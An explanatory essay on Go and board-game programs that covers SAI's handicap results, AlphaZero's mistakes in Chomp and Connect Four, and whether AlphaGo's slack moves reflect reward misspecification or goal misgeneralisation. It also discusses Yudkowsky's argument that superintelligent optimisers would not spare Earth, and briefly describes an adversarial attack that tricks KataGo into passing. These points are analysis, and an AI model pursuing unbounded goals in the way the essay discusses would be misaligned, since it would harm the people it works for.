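SAI, which learned from wins and losses at many values of komi, can already do this on a 9×9 board. Three strong SAI networks played three weaker ones and gave them increasingly large point handicaps. The table gives the share of games the strong networks won, averaged over both colours. The last column is an estimate from the two nearest results.

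| Opponent | No handicap | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points | Handicap for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the three | 72.0% | 52.5% | 23.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% | About 2.2 points |
| Middle | 81.3% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 50.6% | 5.6% | About 6.0 points |
| Weakest | 97.0% | 93.8% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 16.4% | About 6.6 points |

The order is the same as in the even games, but the handicap also gives players a number they can use to set up a fair match, without anyone having to know how many points either side won by.

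The player giving a handicap still wants to win, so the win-lose reward matches that goal, as long as the program trains on suitable games. The best reason to include points is practical, since they help the search compare moves when all the winrates are close to zero.

### Two kinds of perfect play

Morandin and colleagues describe SAI as targeting "a high score, and thus a perfect play". This is score-perfect play, whereas a win-lose reward specifies only winning-perfect play. Kong and colleagues found that a program can fail to reach even that standard. They trained AlphaZero on Chomp and Connect Four, which computers can solve exactly, so they could check every move.

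In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular board. They remove that square and every remaining square directly below it, directly to its right, or both below and to the right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. There are no draws or points, so a win-lose reward captures everything that matters about the result.

The first player can win easily on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. AlphaZero played perfectly in the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where this strategy doesn't work, its first move gave up a winning position in all 60 test games on each board. When the player to move could win, AlphaZero found a winning move 60.9% of the time on the 9×10 board and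 47.4% of the time on the 10×11 board.

The Chomp solver counts a move as correct only if it leaves the opponent in a lost position, and ignores how quickly the game ends. Every mistake in these figures is therefore a move that gave up a winning position.

Connect Four is different. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The solver gives faster wins a higher score. If there are m discs on the board before the winning move, the score is

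(43 − m)/2, rounded down

The second player gets a score of 2 for winning with the 40th disc and 1 for winning with the 42nd, which fills the board. Losses get the same scores with a minus sign, and a draw gets 0. Kong and colleagues count a move as correct only if no other move has a higher score, so winning more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake.

This happened in the one complete game they print for plain AlphaZero. On its second turn, the second player could have forced a win with the 40th disc. It chose a move that would still win, but only with the 42nd. The scores show what kind of mistake each of the eight moves marked wrong was:

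| Type of mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Gave up a win | 3 |
| Turned a draw into a loss | 2 |
| Chose a slower win | 1 |
| Chose a faster loss | 2 |

Five of the eight changed the result under perfect play, and a win-lose reward gives a program no reason to avoid the other three. Across 60 games, AlphaZero matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. The study doesn't divide the 465 mistakes by type, so 78.5% is only a minimum for the share of moves that kept the theoretical result. The true share is probably higher.

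Some of the mistakes were certainly real. The first player can win only by opening in the centre column, and that win comes with the 41st disc, the slowest win the first player can have. On average, the first mistake came at about the second disc, and no game was free of mistakes.

The study also shows that self-play results can be misleading about perfect play. In the Connect Four test games, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent made a mistake. If the same thing happened in training, the value network learned from lost positions labelled as wins. The reward correctly recorded who won each game, which was not always the player who would have won with perfect play.

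To give AlphaZero more information, Kong and colleagues added a training term that made the policy network favour the solver's best moves. They kept self-play, the search and the win-lose value target. In 60 games of Chomp on the 10×11 board, the program then found a winning move on all 793 turns where one existed. On the 9×10 board it did so 94.8% of the time, and 34 of the 60 games had no mistakes. In Connect Four, its agreement with the solver rose only to 84.9%.

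The perfect result showed that the program had learned to win from the start of the game, but it could still make mistakes in positions it would rarely reach. When the researchers tested the same method on randomly chosen positions from the 10×11 board, it found a winning move in only 29 of 35.

In Chomp, the plain reward defined perfect play exactly, but plain AlphaZero failed to learn it. Longer training might have helped, since each Chomp run used 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four run 14,000, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a correct reward doesn't guarantee perfect play, and weaker evidence that AlphaZero's method could never learn these games.

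### An omission or a wrongly learned goal?

Researchers usually call it reward misspecification when a program's reward leaves out something people wanted. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a program learns to pursue something that matched its reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. Both can lead to behaviour nobody intended, but they need different remedies.

Slack moves fit the description of an omitted reward. If moves C and E both win, a program that plays E, the slack move, has done everything it is rewarded for. Changing the reward, or what counts as a win, gives the program a reason to play C.

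The evidence doesn't suggest that the program learned to aim for narrow wins, which would lead it to choose E even when C was clearly safer. Leela Zero's average margin in the blinded comparison with SAI was about six points, too large for a program aiming to win by half a point.

The policy network may still tend to play E even though the reward never encouraged it. This tendency lasts only while playing E barely lowers the winrate.

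DeepZenGo's game against Mi Yuting is closer to a case of a wrongly learned goal, because the komi was one point lower than in training. If Black leads by seven points on the board, Black wins by half a point under the real komi of 6.5, but a network trained for 7.5 evaluates the position as a half-point loss. A program playing Black might then take unnecessary risks and lose a game it had already won. This could also be called a wrong estimate, since the program still tries to win, but the obvious remedy would be to give the network the correct komi rather than to change the reward from wins to points.

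Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of what can happen when a goal leaves something out. People expected a strong program to build up territory early because human players do, but DeepMind had not made territory part of the goal. He called this an "unforeseen maximum", meaning that the best solution for the stated goal was not the one people expected. The omission would have been a fault if DeepMind had wanted large wins, but the program was meant to beat Lee Sedol, so it was at most a surprise.

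### The argument about optimisers in general

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has plenty of resources. Yudkowsky uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of a system that is good at achieving goals. He says that it fights for every pawn unless giving one up leads to something better, and that a version that won just as reliably but let its opponent take a pawn or two would be more complicated to build.

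One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay objects that such a program is sometimes simpler, and gives the example of HexHex, an AlphaGo-like program for the board game Hex that learns only to win and doesn't try hard when that wouldn't affect its chance of winning. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* supports this by showing in its supplement that AlphaZero often wastes moves in Hex. Another commenter points to AlphaGo's half-point wins, which came after moves that gave up points without making the win safer.

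An attack on KataGo, also mentioned in the first reply, is a weaker example. The attacking program leaves a large area that would become KataGo's territory if play continued. KataGo passes because it rates passing and playing on as nearly equal. The attacker then passes too, ending the game, and wins through a quirk of the scoring rules. KataGo gave up the win as well as some points, so it had misjudged the effect of passing. A program that evaluated the position correctly and maximised only its chance of winning would have played on.

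The other examples do refute the claim about simplicity, at least for Go and Hex. AlphaGo gave up points without any extra rule, while KataGo needed an extra term in its goal to keep them. Chess may be different because an extra pawn can become a queen and decide the game. A point in a settled part of a Go board can't become anything more valuable, and late in a game it may have no effect on who wins.

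AlphaGo gives up points when they add little or nothing to its chance of winning, which can't exceed 100%. Its slack moves therefore don't show that powerful optimisers stop short of fully pursuing their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky is concerned with goals that have no such limit, so that a system can always do slightly better by using more energy. He expects an AI with many uncontrolled goals to have at least one of this kind. We can't tell from the Go examples whether he is right about that.

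A program that maximises its chance of winning can have reason to take nearly every point available, even though that chance has an upper limit. It should prefer C to E even for 0.2 percentage points of winrate, and a long enough search will choose C although the policy network favours E. A stronger program might therefore give away fewer points without any change to its reward, as long as those points made the win even slightly safer. If both moves gave exactly the same chance of winning, more search would give it no reason either to keep the points or to give them up.
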